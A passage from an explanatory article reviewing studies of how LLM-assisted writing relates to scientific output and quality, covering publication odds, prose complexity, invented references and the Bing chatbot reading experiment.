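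That 17-point difference comes from an extra fifth of a syllable per word. Getting the same increase from sentence length would take nearly 17 more words per sentence. In a 150-word abstract, replacing "use" with "utilize" fifteen times would be enough, because each swap adds two syllables. An LLM asked to make a text sound more academic can easily make similar changes.

The score depends on the subject as well as the style. A biochemist will tend to score higher than a number theorist because biochemistry requires words with many syllables, such as "phosphorylation". The formula also doesn't measure whether a sentence is clear or true. The team applied it only to abstracts of at least 100 words.

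### The reversal

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average than the others on all three servers and at ICLR. To relate complexity to publication, the team used a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. In its simplest form the model is

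log(odds of publication) = *a* + *b* · C + *g* · L + *d* · C · L

Here C is writing complexity, and L is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and 0 for any other. One extra point of complexity changes the log odds by *b* for other papers and by *b* + *d* for LLM-assisted ones. On arXiv, *b* is 0.004 and *d* is −0.013, so the slope reverses sign, from 0.004 for other papers to −0.009 for LLM-assisted ones.

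The next table converts the team's coefficients into the change in odds when an abstract rises from 1.9 to 2.1 syllables a word. The percentages are calculated from the supplement's rounded figures, so they could be off by a point or two. The last two columns use the version of the model that controls for a preprint's field and month of posting.

| Server | Other papers | LLM-assisted papers | Other papers, with controls | LLM-assisted papers, with controls |
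|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +7% | −14% | +3% | −3% |
| bioRxiv | +3% | −7% | +3% | −3% |
| SSRN | +15% | −8% | +11% | −5% |

The signs are the same on every server, with or without controls. But on arXiv, the fall for LLM-assisted papers shrinks from 14% to 3% after controlling for field and month. Fields differ in how long their words are and how quickly their journals publish, so differences between fields probably explain some of the original pattern.

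Kusumegi and colleagues describe their results as consistent after these controls. The slopes of the two groups do still differ by a statistically significant amount. But the controlled slopes for LLM-assisted papers are only −0.002 or −0.003, and the standard errors on the difference between the groups are 0.001 to 0.002. These figures don't establish that LLM-assisted preprints with more complex prose are less likely to be published. They fit almost as well with there being no relationship. The *Science* article states that the correlation "not only disappears, it inverts". In AIChE's account of the study, complexity "no longer correlated" with publication, which is closer to what the controlled results support.

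At ICLR, the same 17-point increase in complexity was associated with scores 0.05 points lower for LLM-assisted papers and 0.09 points higher for other papers. Both differences are tiny compared with the standard deviation of referees' scores, which is about 1.7.

The team found the same reversal for word length alone and for participial clauses, such as a sentence ending in "highlighting the need for further research". These clauses were about twice as common in LLM-assisted arXiv abstracts as in others, and three times as common on SSRN. Promotional words made up 1.64% of the words in LLM-assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in the rest, and they too were associated with success only in the papers without detected AI help. The two groups differed much less for sentence length. The finding is therefore mostly about vocabulary, although the press described it as being about both long words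 and long sentences.

These extra measures aren't independent confirmation. Many of the words used by the detector are long, promotional or end in "-ing", so among flagged papers, a more complex abstract may simply contain more LLM text. The regression records LLM use only as yes or no, so it can't separate the effect of elaborate prose from that of heavier AI use. If papers that relied more on ChatGPT did worse for any reason, complexity would appear to be the cause.

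### Were LLM-assisted papers published less often?

The reversal compares LLM-assisted papers with one another, so it doesn't answer this question. The regression does allow a direct comparison with other papers, which the team didn't spell out. On arXiv, without controls, the difference in log-odds between an LLM-assisted paper and another paper of the same complexity is

−0.432 − 0.013 · C

The first number means that the odds of publication were 35% lower for LLM-assisted papers, but only at a complexity of 0, which is even denser than the example with 2.1 syllables a word. At −20, the difference is −0.172, which means the odds were about 16% lower. If half the other papers at that level had been published, about 46% of the LLM-assisted ones would have been. Near −33, which corresponds to 25-word sentences with 1.75 syllables a word, the odds were the same for both groups. Among papers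 with plainer abstracts than that, the LLM-assisted ones were more likely to be published.

The same calculation for each server gives these gaps in the odds of publication:

| Server | Complexity −20 | Complexity −4 | Complexity −20, with controls | Complexity −4, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −16% | −32% | −14% | −20% |
| bioRxiv | −9% | −17% | 0% | −6% |
| SSRN | −15% | −31% | −2% | −15% |

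Controlling for field and month nearly halves the first arXiv coefficient, from −0.432 to −0.233, and shrinks the second proportionally more, from −0.013 to −0.004. At a complexity score of −20 the two changes almost cancel, so the gap barely changes, but the score at which it disappears drops to about −58, close to plain English. With controls, the arXiv data therefore support the claim that LLM-assisted papers did worse at most levels of complexity more strongly than the claim that complex prose widened the gap. The bioRxiv and SSRN data better support the second claim, since they show almost no gap at −20 and a visible one only in denser prose.

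For ICLR, the gap in referees' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, is −0.243 − 0.008 · C. This is about −0.08 points when C is −20 and −0.21 points when C is −4. If one referee in twelve gave a 5 instead of a 6, the average would fall by 0.08.

The supplement lists a standard error of 0.003 for the first ICLR coefficient, which is almost certainly a mistake. Even if LLM-assisted papers had received half of the 28,000 scores, the standard error would be about 0.02, given how much the scores vary. The coefficient is still large relative to a standard error of 0.02, but the ICLR result is less precise than the reported figure suggests.

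Sharma and colleagues found a much bigger gap at the same conference. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds combined, referees writing without detected AI help gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. Sharma and colleagues ran their detector on the full text of each paper instead of the abstract, and it flagged only 3.3% of papers in the latest round. A paper needs a lot of LLM text to be flagged this way. The larger gap may therefore reflect heavy LLM use, while the Cornell team's abstract scores don't separate heavy users from people who used an LLM to polish a few sentences.

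### Other reasons for worse outcomes

Even a well-established gap in outcomes would not show that the science was worse. LLM use rose through 2023 and 2024, so LLM-assisted preprints were newer on average and had less time to reach a journal. The team controlled for the month of posting, which accounts for age but not for authors who post LLM-assisted drafts at an earlier stage and submit them to a journal later. All ICLR submissions had the same deadline, so a difference in age can't explain the gap there.

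Missed publications are a smaller worry. On SSRN, the team looked for later publications by exact title. A hand check of 50 papers found 5 publications that this search had missed. Two were in venues that OpenAlex doesn't cover, and three had slightly altered titles, such as one that had switched to British spelling. The team then allowed titles to differ by up to five characters, which found about 5% more matches and left the pattern unchanged. The remaining misses would create a false gap only if they were more common among LLM-assisted papers. That could happen if LLM-assisted papers appear more often in small journals that OpenAlex doesn't cover, and a check of 50 papers is too small to rule that out.

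A more serious possibility is that researchers who write weaker papers are more likely to use LLMs. Sharma and colleagues warn that less experienced researchers may both use LLMs more and produce weaker work for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu and colleagues' finding that AI writing grew fastest among less established scientists makes this more likely. If a first-year student uses ChatGPT to write a paper and it is rejected, it might well have been rejected anyway.

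Kusumegi and colleagues concede that they "cannot rule out all confounding factors". They checked that LLM-assisted papers had more complex prose among both Asian-named and white authors, but this check did not cover publication outcomes. Their published models of quality include no information about authors. Their analysis of reference lists, however, includes versions that compare papers by the same first author and the same last author. Doing the same for publication outcomes would show whether scientists' LLM-assisted papers do worse than their other papers. This would control for lasting differences between scientists, but a scientist might still use ChatGPT for the projects they care about least.

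Lepp and Smith's interviews suggest that referees may also mark papers down for sounding like AI. This could explain both the gap and the reversal, because the LLM-assisted abstracts with the longest words probably also sound the most like ChatGPT. The Cornell team did not test this explanation.

Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen review of each ICLR paper as a rough measure of its quality, then looked at the scores from the other referees. When the set-aside score was 3 or lower, referees who worked without AI help scored LLM-assisted papers about one point lower than the rest. When it was 8 or higher, the difference was close to zero. This is some evidence that the referees weren't just reacting to the style of LLM-assisted writing, since a dislike of the style should have lowered the scores of strong papers too.

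The test's top group contained only 29 LLM-assisted papers, and a set-aside referee who disliked AI prose would have kept some good papers out of it. A single score is also a poor measure of quality, so the LLM-assisted papers in the bottom group may have been worse than the others there. Still, weaker papers explain the result better than a blanket prejudice against AI prose does.

An experiment with AI systems as referees points in a similar direction. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that the AI reviewers did not penalize papers for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them marked papers down for disclosing that AI had done all the work. This is only weak evidence of how a human referee in 2023 would have treated a paper they merely suspected of using ChatGPT.

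### When polish becomes cheap

The team explains the reversal by the effort that good prose used to take. Writing a dense but precise abstract required time and a command of the subject, and people who made that effort had often taken care over the research too. An editor with forty manuscripts could therefore treat the writing as a rough clue to the quality of the research. Economists would call this a signal, and it works only while it is harder to produce for people with weak work than for people with strong work. An LLM makes it almost effortless for both. De Vaan told AIChE that an LLM's complex description can end up "making something not as great look really good".

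Suppose a field produces 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones a year. When polishing a paper takes two weeks, 80 of the strong papers and 30 of the weak ones are polished, so a reader who picks a polished paper gets a strong one 73% of the time. When polishing takes two minutes, 95 strong papers and 90 weak ones are polished, and the reader's chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% from picking any paper at random.

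In this example, polished writing no longer indicates quality, but it doesn't indicate weakness either. For polish to go with weaker work, researchers with weak papers would have to use LLMs more heavily than those with strong ones, or referees would have to mark papers down for the style. Either may be happening, but neither follows from polish becoming easier to produce. That change implies a slope near zero between polish and quality, which is roughly what the team found for LLM-assisted preprints after controlling for field and month.

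Readers usually can't tell which abstracts an LLM has touched, so the relationship between complexity and outcomes across all papers matters most to them. On arXiv, where 14.7% of papers were flagged as LLM-assisted, the coefficients without controls imply a combined slope of about 0.002. That is still positive, but half the slope for papers without detected AI help. By the same arithmetic, the slope would reach zero once about 31% of papers were LLM-assisted, or 50% using the coefficients with controls. Both figures would be lower if the calculation accounted for LLM-assisted papers being more complex and less often published. Recent estimates of LLM use in astronomy and biomedicine are above both figures. But the coefficients come from early adopters and may differ now that most scientists in those fields use LLMs.

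The argument also assumes that complex prose was a sign of quality before ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues cite earlier research linking it to citations and write of "the rapid erosion of a traditional heuristic". Their own analysis can't show erosion, because it compares flagged and unflagged papers that all date from 2023 or later. AIChE wrongly described it as a comparison of papers from before and after LLMs.

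*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared ICLR submissions from before and after ChatGPT's release, using 28,358 papers from 2017 to 2025. Up to the 2023 conference, whose deadline fell before the release, papers that were easier to read had a slightly better chance of acceptance. In 2024 and 2025 the relationship reversed and grew stronger, and papers with somewhat difficult wording and short sentences were more likely to be accepted.

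The later result is compatible with the Cornell one. Most submissions in 2024 were probably not LLM-assisted, and the Cornell team also found that more complex writing went with higher scores in unassisted submissions. The earlier result is harder to reconcile with the idea that complex writing was traditionally a signal of quality. If simpler prose used to score better at ICLR, reviewers there had no preference for complexity that LLMs could undermine. This casts doubt on the idea but doesn't refute it, because the early correlations were weak and Jung and colleagues analysed whole manuscripts instead of abstracts. Other fields may also have had different habits.

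If readers do lose the clue, Kusumegi and colleagues expect some of them to fall back on an author's reputation or university instead.

### Does the timing criticism apply?

The criticism by Renault and colleagues doesn't apply to the quality analysis, because that analysis uses no adoption dates. Kusumegi and colleagues noted in their reply that the criticism concerns only the output estimate.

Both analyses use the same detector, and its false alarms create another problem here. If people who naturally write like ChatGPT have always had different publication chances, for instance because the style is common in certain countries or subfields, the flagged group will differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to AI. Retraining the detector on other LLMs doesn't rule this out, because the new versions also rely on vocabulary.

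A placebo test like the ones that Renault and colleagues ran on output would help show whether LLMs explain the reversal. The team could run the same detector on preprints from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, treat the flagged ones as "LLM-assisted", and check which had appeared in a journal or conference eighteen months later. If complex writing went with worse outcomes among those papers as well, the reversal would reflect a style of writing that predates AI. If it went with better outcomes, as in other papers, the case that LLMs changed something would be considerably stronger. The team already has most of the data, since its preprint collection goes back to 2018, but neither the article nor its supplement reports such a test.

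## What do other studies find about AI, output and quality?

Anyone can post a preprint, so the extra papers in the Cornell study could be ones that no journal would accept. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) of the University of Basel, counts peer-reviewed articles instead. It studies social and behavioural scientists whose vocabulary had shifted towards that of LLMs. By 2025, their output had risen by 72% relative to that of similar colleagues, and their articles appeared in journals of about the same standing as before. In January 2026, Filimonovic and colleagues summarized an earlier version for ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, as more papers "without any decline in quality".

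### How the Basel study worked

The team searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, for English-language articles from 2019 to 2025 in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They started with 65 words that earlier research had linked to LLMs and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They then calculated what share of the words in each author's titles and abstracts came from this list in 2019 to 2022 and in 2023 to 2025. If the share rose at all, they labelled the author an LLM-assisted writer.

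The Basel team then paired each of 53,709 labelled authors with an unlabelled one who had a similar publication record, career length, field, gender and linguistic distance from English. Like the Cornell team, they used a Poisson regression to compare how the two groups' output had changed since 2022. The Basel team converted their coefficients into true percentages.

| Year | Rise in articles, January 2026 summary | Rise in articles, October 2026 version | Change in average journal rank, January summary | Change in average journal rank, October version |
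|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15% | 19% | +1.3% | +0.25% (could be chance) |
| 2024 | 36% | 42% | +2.0% | about +1% |
| 2025 | – | 72% | – | about +1% |

Authors in the sample published an average of 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% rise is 0.46 extra articles a year, or one about every 26 months. Other ways of labelling and pairing authors gave estimates for 2025 from 52% to 88%. The lowest estimate came from labelling authors only by papers they wrote alone, where it is clear whose wording changed.

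The 2025 rise was 97% in countries whose languages are far from English, such as China and Japan, and 57% in English-speaking ones. It was 82% for early-career researchers and 64% for senior ones. Men and women both gained about 72%. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that men's output on SSRN grew more than women's after ChatGPT's release. They looked at everyone's output, while the Basel team looked only at the gains of people who seemed to use LLMs, so both results can be true if more men than women started using LLMs.

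### Does it avoid the timing problem?

In the Basel study, each author has one label for the whole period and the comparison starts from 2022 for everyone, so adoption isn't dated by first detection. No month or year has to be free of LLM vocabulary to count as "before", so the study doesn't have the quiet months that Renault and colleagues found in the Cornell design.

But the label still depends on output, since every extra article is another chance to use a word from the list. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this "may bias the estimated association upward" and point out that the Cornell study has the same weakness.

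A simple calculation suggests how large the bias could be. Suppose every author publishes at random at an average rate of 0.64 articles a year and never used a marker word before 2023. The words then appear in 10% of abstracts in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, regardless of author, and don't affect how much anyone publishes. As in the study, everyone in the sample has published at least once since ChatGPT's release. The middle columns below follow from these assumptions and are not published results.

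| Year | Articles per labelled author | Articles per unlabelled author | False rise | Published rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 6% | 19% |
| 2024 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 40% | 42% |
| 2025 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 84% | 72% |

The false rise grows because the marker words become more common, so authors who published a lot in 2025 were the most likely to get the label. The percentages of abstracts are made up, and the close match with the published results is partly luck. Real authors also used some of these words before 2023, so one later use isn't always enough to label them, which weakens the bias. Still, the bias could in principle produce an effect of this size, as well as the steady growth that the team attributes to wider and more skilful use of LLMs.

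One of the team's own checks also suggests this. Authors whose share of marker words barely rose are the least certain to have used an LLM, so excluding them should make a real effect larger. When the team required a larger increase, the 2025 estimate instead fell from 72% to 66% and then to 59%. The stricter threshold probably excluded many prolific authors who had used a marker word once among many abstracts, since their increases are the smallest. The estimate could also have fallen because the threshold moved light LLM users into the comparison group.

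The rise in 2023 is another reason for doubt. Social science journals are slow, and researchers had finished many of the articles published that year before ChatGPT existed. LLMs could have helped with late revisions, but revisions seem unlikely to explain a 19% increase in published articles within a year. The two groups' output moved together before 2023 because the team had paired authors by how much they published in each of those years, so the similarity isn't reassuring.

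The labels do capture a real change in writing. The vocabulary in labelled authors' abstracts became more varied, by 10% relative to the comparison group in 2025, on a measure that doesn't use the marker words. But the study has no placebo test with neutral words, like the one the Cornell study's critics ran. It would also help to label authors by their articles from 2023 and 2024 and count only their articles from 2025, so that the articles used for labelling aren't counted as output.

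### What does journal rank measure?

The Basel team measures quality by the SCImago Journal Rank, which scores a journal by how often other journals cite it and gives more weight to citations from prestigious ones. They fixed each journal's score at its 2019 value, so a journal's own rise or fall can't affect the result. The average score in 2022 was about 3.9, so the 1% improvement is 0.04 points. The improvement disappears when the team labels authors using only their solo papers.

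Some changes at the extremes don't show up in the average. By 2025, labelled authors' best journal of the year ranked about 5% higher than it otherwise would have, and their worst ranked about 3% lower. Much of this is because authors who publish more articles tend to have both a higher-ranked best journal and a lower-ranked worst one. With the number of articles held constant, the best journal still ranked 2.8% higher, and the drop in the worst journal's rank was small enough to be chance. This is modest evidence that some authors put the time they saved into their strongest projects.

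"No decline in quality" overstates the Basel result, because Scopus lists only articles that journals accepted. Suppose an economist used to submit four papers a year and publish three. With an LLM, she submits six and publishes four, and the average rank of her journals doesn't change. Her output rises by a third, but her success rate drops from 75% to 67%. The Basel study would record a gain in output with no loss of quality. The Cornell study, which measures whether each preprint was published, would record worse outcomes. The two teams' results on quality are therefore compatible.

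The evidence on citations is also inconclusive. According to Filimonovic and colleagues, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025) found that ChatGPT-assisted preprints got more views and downloads than others but were not cited more or published in better journals. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gain as small as the Basel one. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI* (2025) cites an analysis by Cheng and colleagues that linked more AI text in preprints to more citations. A link like this could come from differences between fields, since computer scientists use LLMs heavily and cite new work quickly.

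### How much time do scientists say they save?

Surveys ask scientists about their AI use, so they don't need detectors. Codreanu and colleagues report that the 637 scientists surveyed by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could then do the same work in about 38, leaving time for about 18% more work. That is close to the 17.3% rise in one of the Cornell team's later analyses and far below the 36% to 72% in the best-known estimates.

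The comparison is rough. Tools were better in 2026 than in the years the Cornell study covers, so they probably saved less time in those earlier years. But a scientist with a backlog of finished experiments could use seven extra hours a week to produce papers quite quickly, at least until the backlog was cleared.

Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Hall also notes that the team recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

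About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. An LLM can quickly suggest protein interactions, but biologists still have to test them in the lab. The Cornell study found a larger percentage rise in output on bioRxiv than on arXiv, even though biologists should gain less from LLMs than theorists do if experiments limit output. Biologists may have had more results waiting to be written up, or the method may have inflated the two figures by different amounts.

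OpenAI's study of 1,819 academic scientists, by Liao and colleagues, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. A Chinese news report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), gives the split as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. It also reports that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, meaning they sent at least three such messages. They asked it to propose a research question in about 23% of those messages, but more often brought a question or idea of their own.

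The OpenAI team also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. If that applied to a whole 45-hour week, AI would save them more than 20 hours, three times the saving found in the other survey. The two figures are consistent if scientists use AI for only part of their work. For example, someone who uses AI to do 15 hours of weekly work in 8 saves seven hours and works about 1.9 times as fast on those tasks.

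*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that scientists using ChatGPT said they gained most in coding, which they said would take nearly three times as long without AI. About 45% said that having to check and correct the answers limited their value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported speed-up, arguing that people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, because everyone in the study had signed up for a free research plan. The OpenAI team used software to sort the messages without reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant the team couldn't check the categories by hand.

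Studies that detect AI from wording count people who use ChatGPT only for code as non-users. In the Basel data, authors in coding-heavy subfields had a larger rise by 2025 (97%) than those in writing-heavy ones (62%), although the coding-heavy group had only 2,122 people. Some of what the study credits to AI-assisted writing may come from AI-assisted programming.

### Where does the saved time go?

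A scientist who saves a day a week can improve the current paper or start the next one sooner. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, and three colleagues built a mathematical model of that choice in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They based it on research into how animals look for food. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer berries as it picks, and at some point it does better to fly to the next bush. If the bushes are close together, it should leave each one sooner, with more berries still on it.

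In the model, a research project begins with a discovery phase of fixed length, after which the scientist knows what the project could be worth. The scientist then drops it or develops it. Developing it takes a fixed amount of required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript, and then as much optional work as the scientist likes, such as follow-up experiments, extra analyses and better prose. Each further month of optional work adds less than the one before. The scientist aims for the most scientific value per month over a whole career:

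value per month = average value obtained per project ÷ average time spent per project

The best rule is to keep improving a paper until another month on it would add less than this long-run average. When the average rises, a month spent elsewhere is worth more, so the best time to move on comes sooner.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. All the projects are worth the same, and discovery and required work together take nine months. A project reaches half of its full value after one month of optional work, two-thirds after two months and three-quarters after three months.

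| What the LLM speeds up | Discovery and required work, months | Best amount of optional work, months | Share of the project's value obtained | Projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 75% | 1 |
| Discovery and required work only | 4 | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| Optional work only, fourfold | 9 | 1.5 | 86% | 1.1 |
| Everything, twofold | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 2 |

In the second row, the scientist finishes twice as many papers, but each is less thorough. Duede and colleagues warn of this outcome, saying that LLMs will push scientists to "do more, less well". In the third row, papers improve instead, because extra analyses take less effort and more of them become worth doing.

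The last row follows from the model's structure, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If every stage speeds up by the same factor, the best plan is to do the same work in less time, so thoroughness doesn't change. The warning therefore applies only if LLMs speed up discovery and required work more than optional work. They may not, since scientists report their largest time savings in coding, and much of the optional work in a quantitative paper is coding extra checks.

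Real projects differ in value, so scientists also have to decide which ones to finish. Faster discovery makes them pickier because they can soon find a better idea, while a reduction in the work required makes them less picky because a mediocre result now takes little effort to publish. Duede and colleagues expect scientists to become pickier in some technical fields and less picky in fields that rely on fieldwork, where LLMs mostly speed up analysis and writing.

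The model makes favourable assumptions about LLMs, namely that they are free and make no mistakes. It also assumes that time is the only scarce resource and that journals, funders and universities don't react. In a Chinese news report on the model, *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差* (李, 2026), Bergstrom blames incentives that favour quantity over quality and says he would judge a candidate for tenure on their five best papers. That may be good advice, but the model's result doesn't depend on bad incentives, because the scientist in it cares only about the total scientific value of their papers, not the number, and still polishes each one less.

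Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects on roughly these grounds. He told the same outlet that LLMs make people more productive, that scientists can choose whether to use them and how much to refine a project, and that getting more science may be worth some loss of polish. Under its assumptions, the model supports him. In the second row of the example, the value obtained per year rises from 0.75 of a full project to 1.33, even though each paper is worse.

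But the model includes only the author's time. Two papers at 67% may contain more science than one at 75%, but they also need twice as many referees and take longer to read. Whether the trade is worth it for science as a whole depends on that extra work.

*More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) describes an older model, the "natural selection of bad science", in which researchers with longer publication lists win more funding and train more successors. In this model, careful groups publish less and gradually disappear, even if no one is careless on purpose. The paper argues that the growth of research teams complicates this model. If the older model is right, though, a tool that makes papers easier to produce would give less careful groups a further advantage.

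### Invented references

LLMs sometimes cite works that don't exist. These citations are useful for studying quality because they are clearly errors, regardless of how a referee judges the prose. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The team included four of the Cornell study's six authors: Yin, Ginsparg, de Vaan and Stuart.

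They searched for each cited title in two large research catalogues, which together contained 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used an LLM to set aside non-academic sources and repair garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but typing errors and obscure sources had also left some unmatched before ChatGPT. The team therefore counted only the excess over the earlier rate as invented, which lets them estimate how many references are fake without having to decide which ones.

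| Source | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from these four sources contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. An arXiv paper in their data has about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every nine papers. Papers in which at least half the references have no match became only slightly more common, except on SSRN, where their share rose by 2 percentage points. Far more papers contain one or two invented references but otherwise look normal.

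Invented references were more common in papers and subfields with more signs of LLM writing, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields. A fake reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it means that none of the authors looked up the work they were citing, and they may have left other things unchecked too.

Journals catch few of these errors. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. On arXiv, moderators reject papers with fake references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the fake references get through. Both the Cornell and Basel teams use passing peer review as a sign of quality, but it is weak evidence that a paper's references are real.

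Zhao and colleagues also found that, on arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% less before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. By 2025, they had caught up, and their output had grown 1.9 times as much as the comparison group's. On SSRN, it had grown 3.1 times as much. Zhao's team sees this as a possible sign that LLMs help inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of unreliable work.

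That may be right, but much of the pattern could have other causes. People early in their careers usually publish more over time, with or without an LLM, and authors who post more papers have more chances to include a fake reference.

### AI-polished and AI-generated papers

Invented references also help to distinguish LLM-written content from LLM editing, which word counts mix together. A physicist who asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar of a finished paper is unlikely to pick up a fake reference, but one who asks it to write the literature review may well do so. LLM vocabulary spread through papers in early 2023, but invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024, by which time LLMs were contributing to the content of papers as well as the style. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects newer tools that search the literature and supply citations.

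The Cornell and Basel results come mostly from the earlier kind of use, so they are weak evidence about papers in which AI chose the question, ran the analysis or wrote the text. Those papers need separate tests, and researchers have started by testing the individual steps.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had LLMs generate research ideas from recent preprints. 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and said whether they would adopt it. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, unless asked. Scientists do this more readily. In a separate analysis of 39 million papers, claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, though other things also changed in those years, so LLMs may not be the cause. If AI-generated research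 avoids null results, it will leave out findings that stop other people from looking for effects that don't exist.

Evans also found that automated evaluators, including LLM judges, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A high score from an AI referee is therefore weak evidence that an AI-generated paper is good.

The results for analysis are more impressive. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) gave an LLM the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles. In 496 cases, it found a way to run a calculation more than ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy. In 923 cases, about one in five, it developed a new extension that fitted the original article's aims and assumptions. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) An extension is much less than a new paper, and it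 starts from a question and a dataset that economists had already chosen, but it still adds research content, which goes well beyond polishing.

The LLM also flagged discrepancies between the published results and the authors' code and data in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be anything from a rounding slip to a serious mistake, so this doesn't mean that most of the findings are wrong. Most of these articles probably predate ChatGPT, since five journals would need many years to publish so many. Research contained errors before AI, so a count of errors in AI-assisted papers means little without a count for older ones. Running the same workflow on articles from 2019 and from 2025 would provide both.

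### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team could observe.

| Study | What counts as AI use | What counts as output | What counts as quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | At least one abstract above the detection threshold | Preprints | Publication by mid-2024, referees' scores |
| Filimonovic and colleagues | More LLM vocabulary than the author used before 2023 | Peer-reviewed articles | Journal rank |
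| Liu and colleagues | Estimated AI share of introductions and discussions | Published biomedical papers | Not measured |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Scientists' own reports | Hours saved | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | Signs of LLM writing in arXiv abstracts | Papers by the senior author | Whether cited works exist |

The largest output gains, from 36% to 72%, come from studies that use the same papers to identify LLM users and to count their output. The gains shrink when researchers weaken that link. The Cornell team, for example, found a gain of 7% after matching authors on their output in the adoption month. The time scientists report saving would allow a gain of perhaps 18%. LLMs may well raise output by more than that in some groups, but the evidence for very large gains comes mainly from the study designs most likely to exaggerate them.

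Findings on quality depend on which papers a team can see. Evans, who edits two journals, told 李 that submissions had risen ninefold and that more than 90% were "AI slop". This is one editor's impression, not a count. But if he rejects those papers, none of them will appear in Scopus, so authors in the Basel data can look as good as ever while editors elsewhere struggle with many bad manuscripts.

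Journals could check this because they keep records of the manuscripts they reject. If they ran a detector on every submission, they could compare each author's number of submissions and acceptance rate before and after 2022. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted submissions received lower scores at ICLR, where the reviews of rejected papers are public.

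## Does AI widen or narrow the research that scientists read and cite?

Kusumegi and colleagues concluded that LLMs widen the range of research that scientists read and cite. Some researchers had expected the opposite, because famous papers may be overrepresented in the text that LLMs learn from. The team's evidence is weaker than they suggest, and a large study in *Nature* found that papers using AI as a research tool cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

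### The Bing experiment

Microsoft launched Bing's GPT-4 chatbot on 7 February 2023, a date that doesn't depend on any scientist's output. The Cornell team compared how the mix of papers opened on arXiv changed after that date for visitors from Bing and for visitors from Google.

arXiv's logs don't name visitors, so the team identified them by a scrambled code based on cookies and internet addresses. They kept only people who had come from the same search engine both before and after the launch, and dropped anyone with more than 1,000 visits as a probable robot. People who first tried Bing because of the chatbot are therefore not in the sample, and their different interests can't explain the result.

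Compared with Google users, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate after the launch. The median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years (about two months), and those works had fewer citations. The team suggests that LLMs are good at finding material buried in long texts. But their "books" include single chapters that authors had posted on arXiv, and a chapter is often no longer than a paper.

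The logs don't record whether a visitor from Bing had used the chatbot or the ordinary search box. Kusumegi and colleagues consider their 26.3% estimate conservative because ordinary searches dilute the chatbot's effect. But the effect on chatbot users must then have been much larger. If half of the visits came through the chatbot, those visitors must have opened books about 1.5 times as often as before, or 3.6 times as often if only a tenth did. The smaller the chatbot's share, the more likely it is that something else contributed, such as a change in Bing's ordinary rankings.

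The team also cautions that people open and cite papers for many reasons besides using their contents. The logs exclude anyone who got an answer from the chatbot without opening the paper. They also cover all arXiv visitors, including students and members of the public.

### What adopters cited

To find out whether reference lists changed too, the team collected 101.6 million citations from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another open catalogue of research. These covered 98% of the bioRxiv papers and 92% of the arXiv papers, but only 48% of those on SSRN. The team then compared adopters with non-adopters in the same way as for output. Kusumegi and colleagues give these changes for each server:

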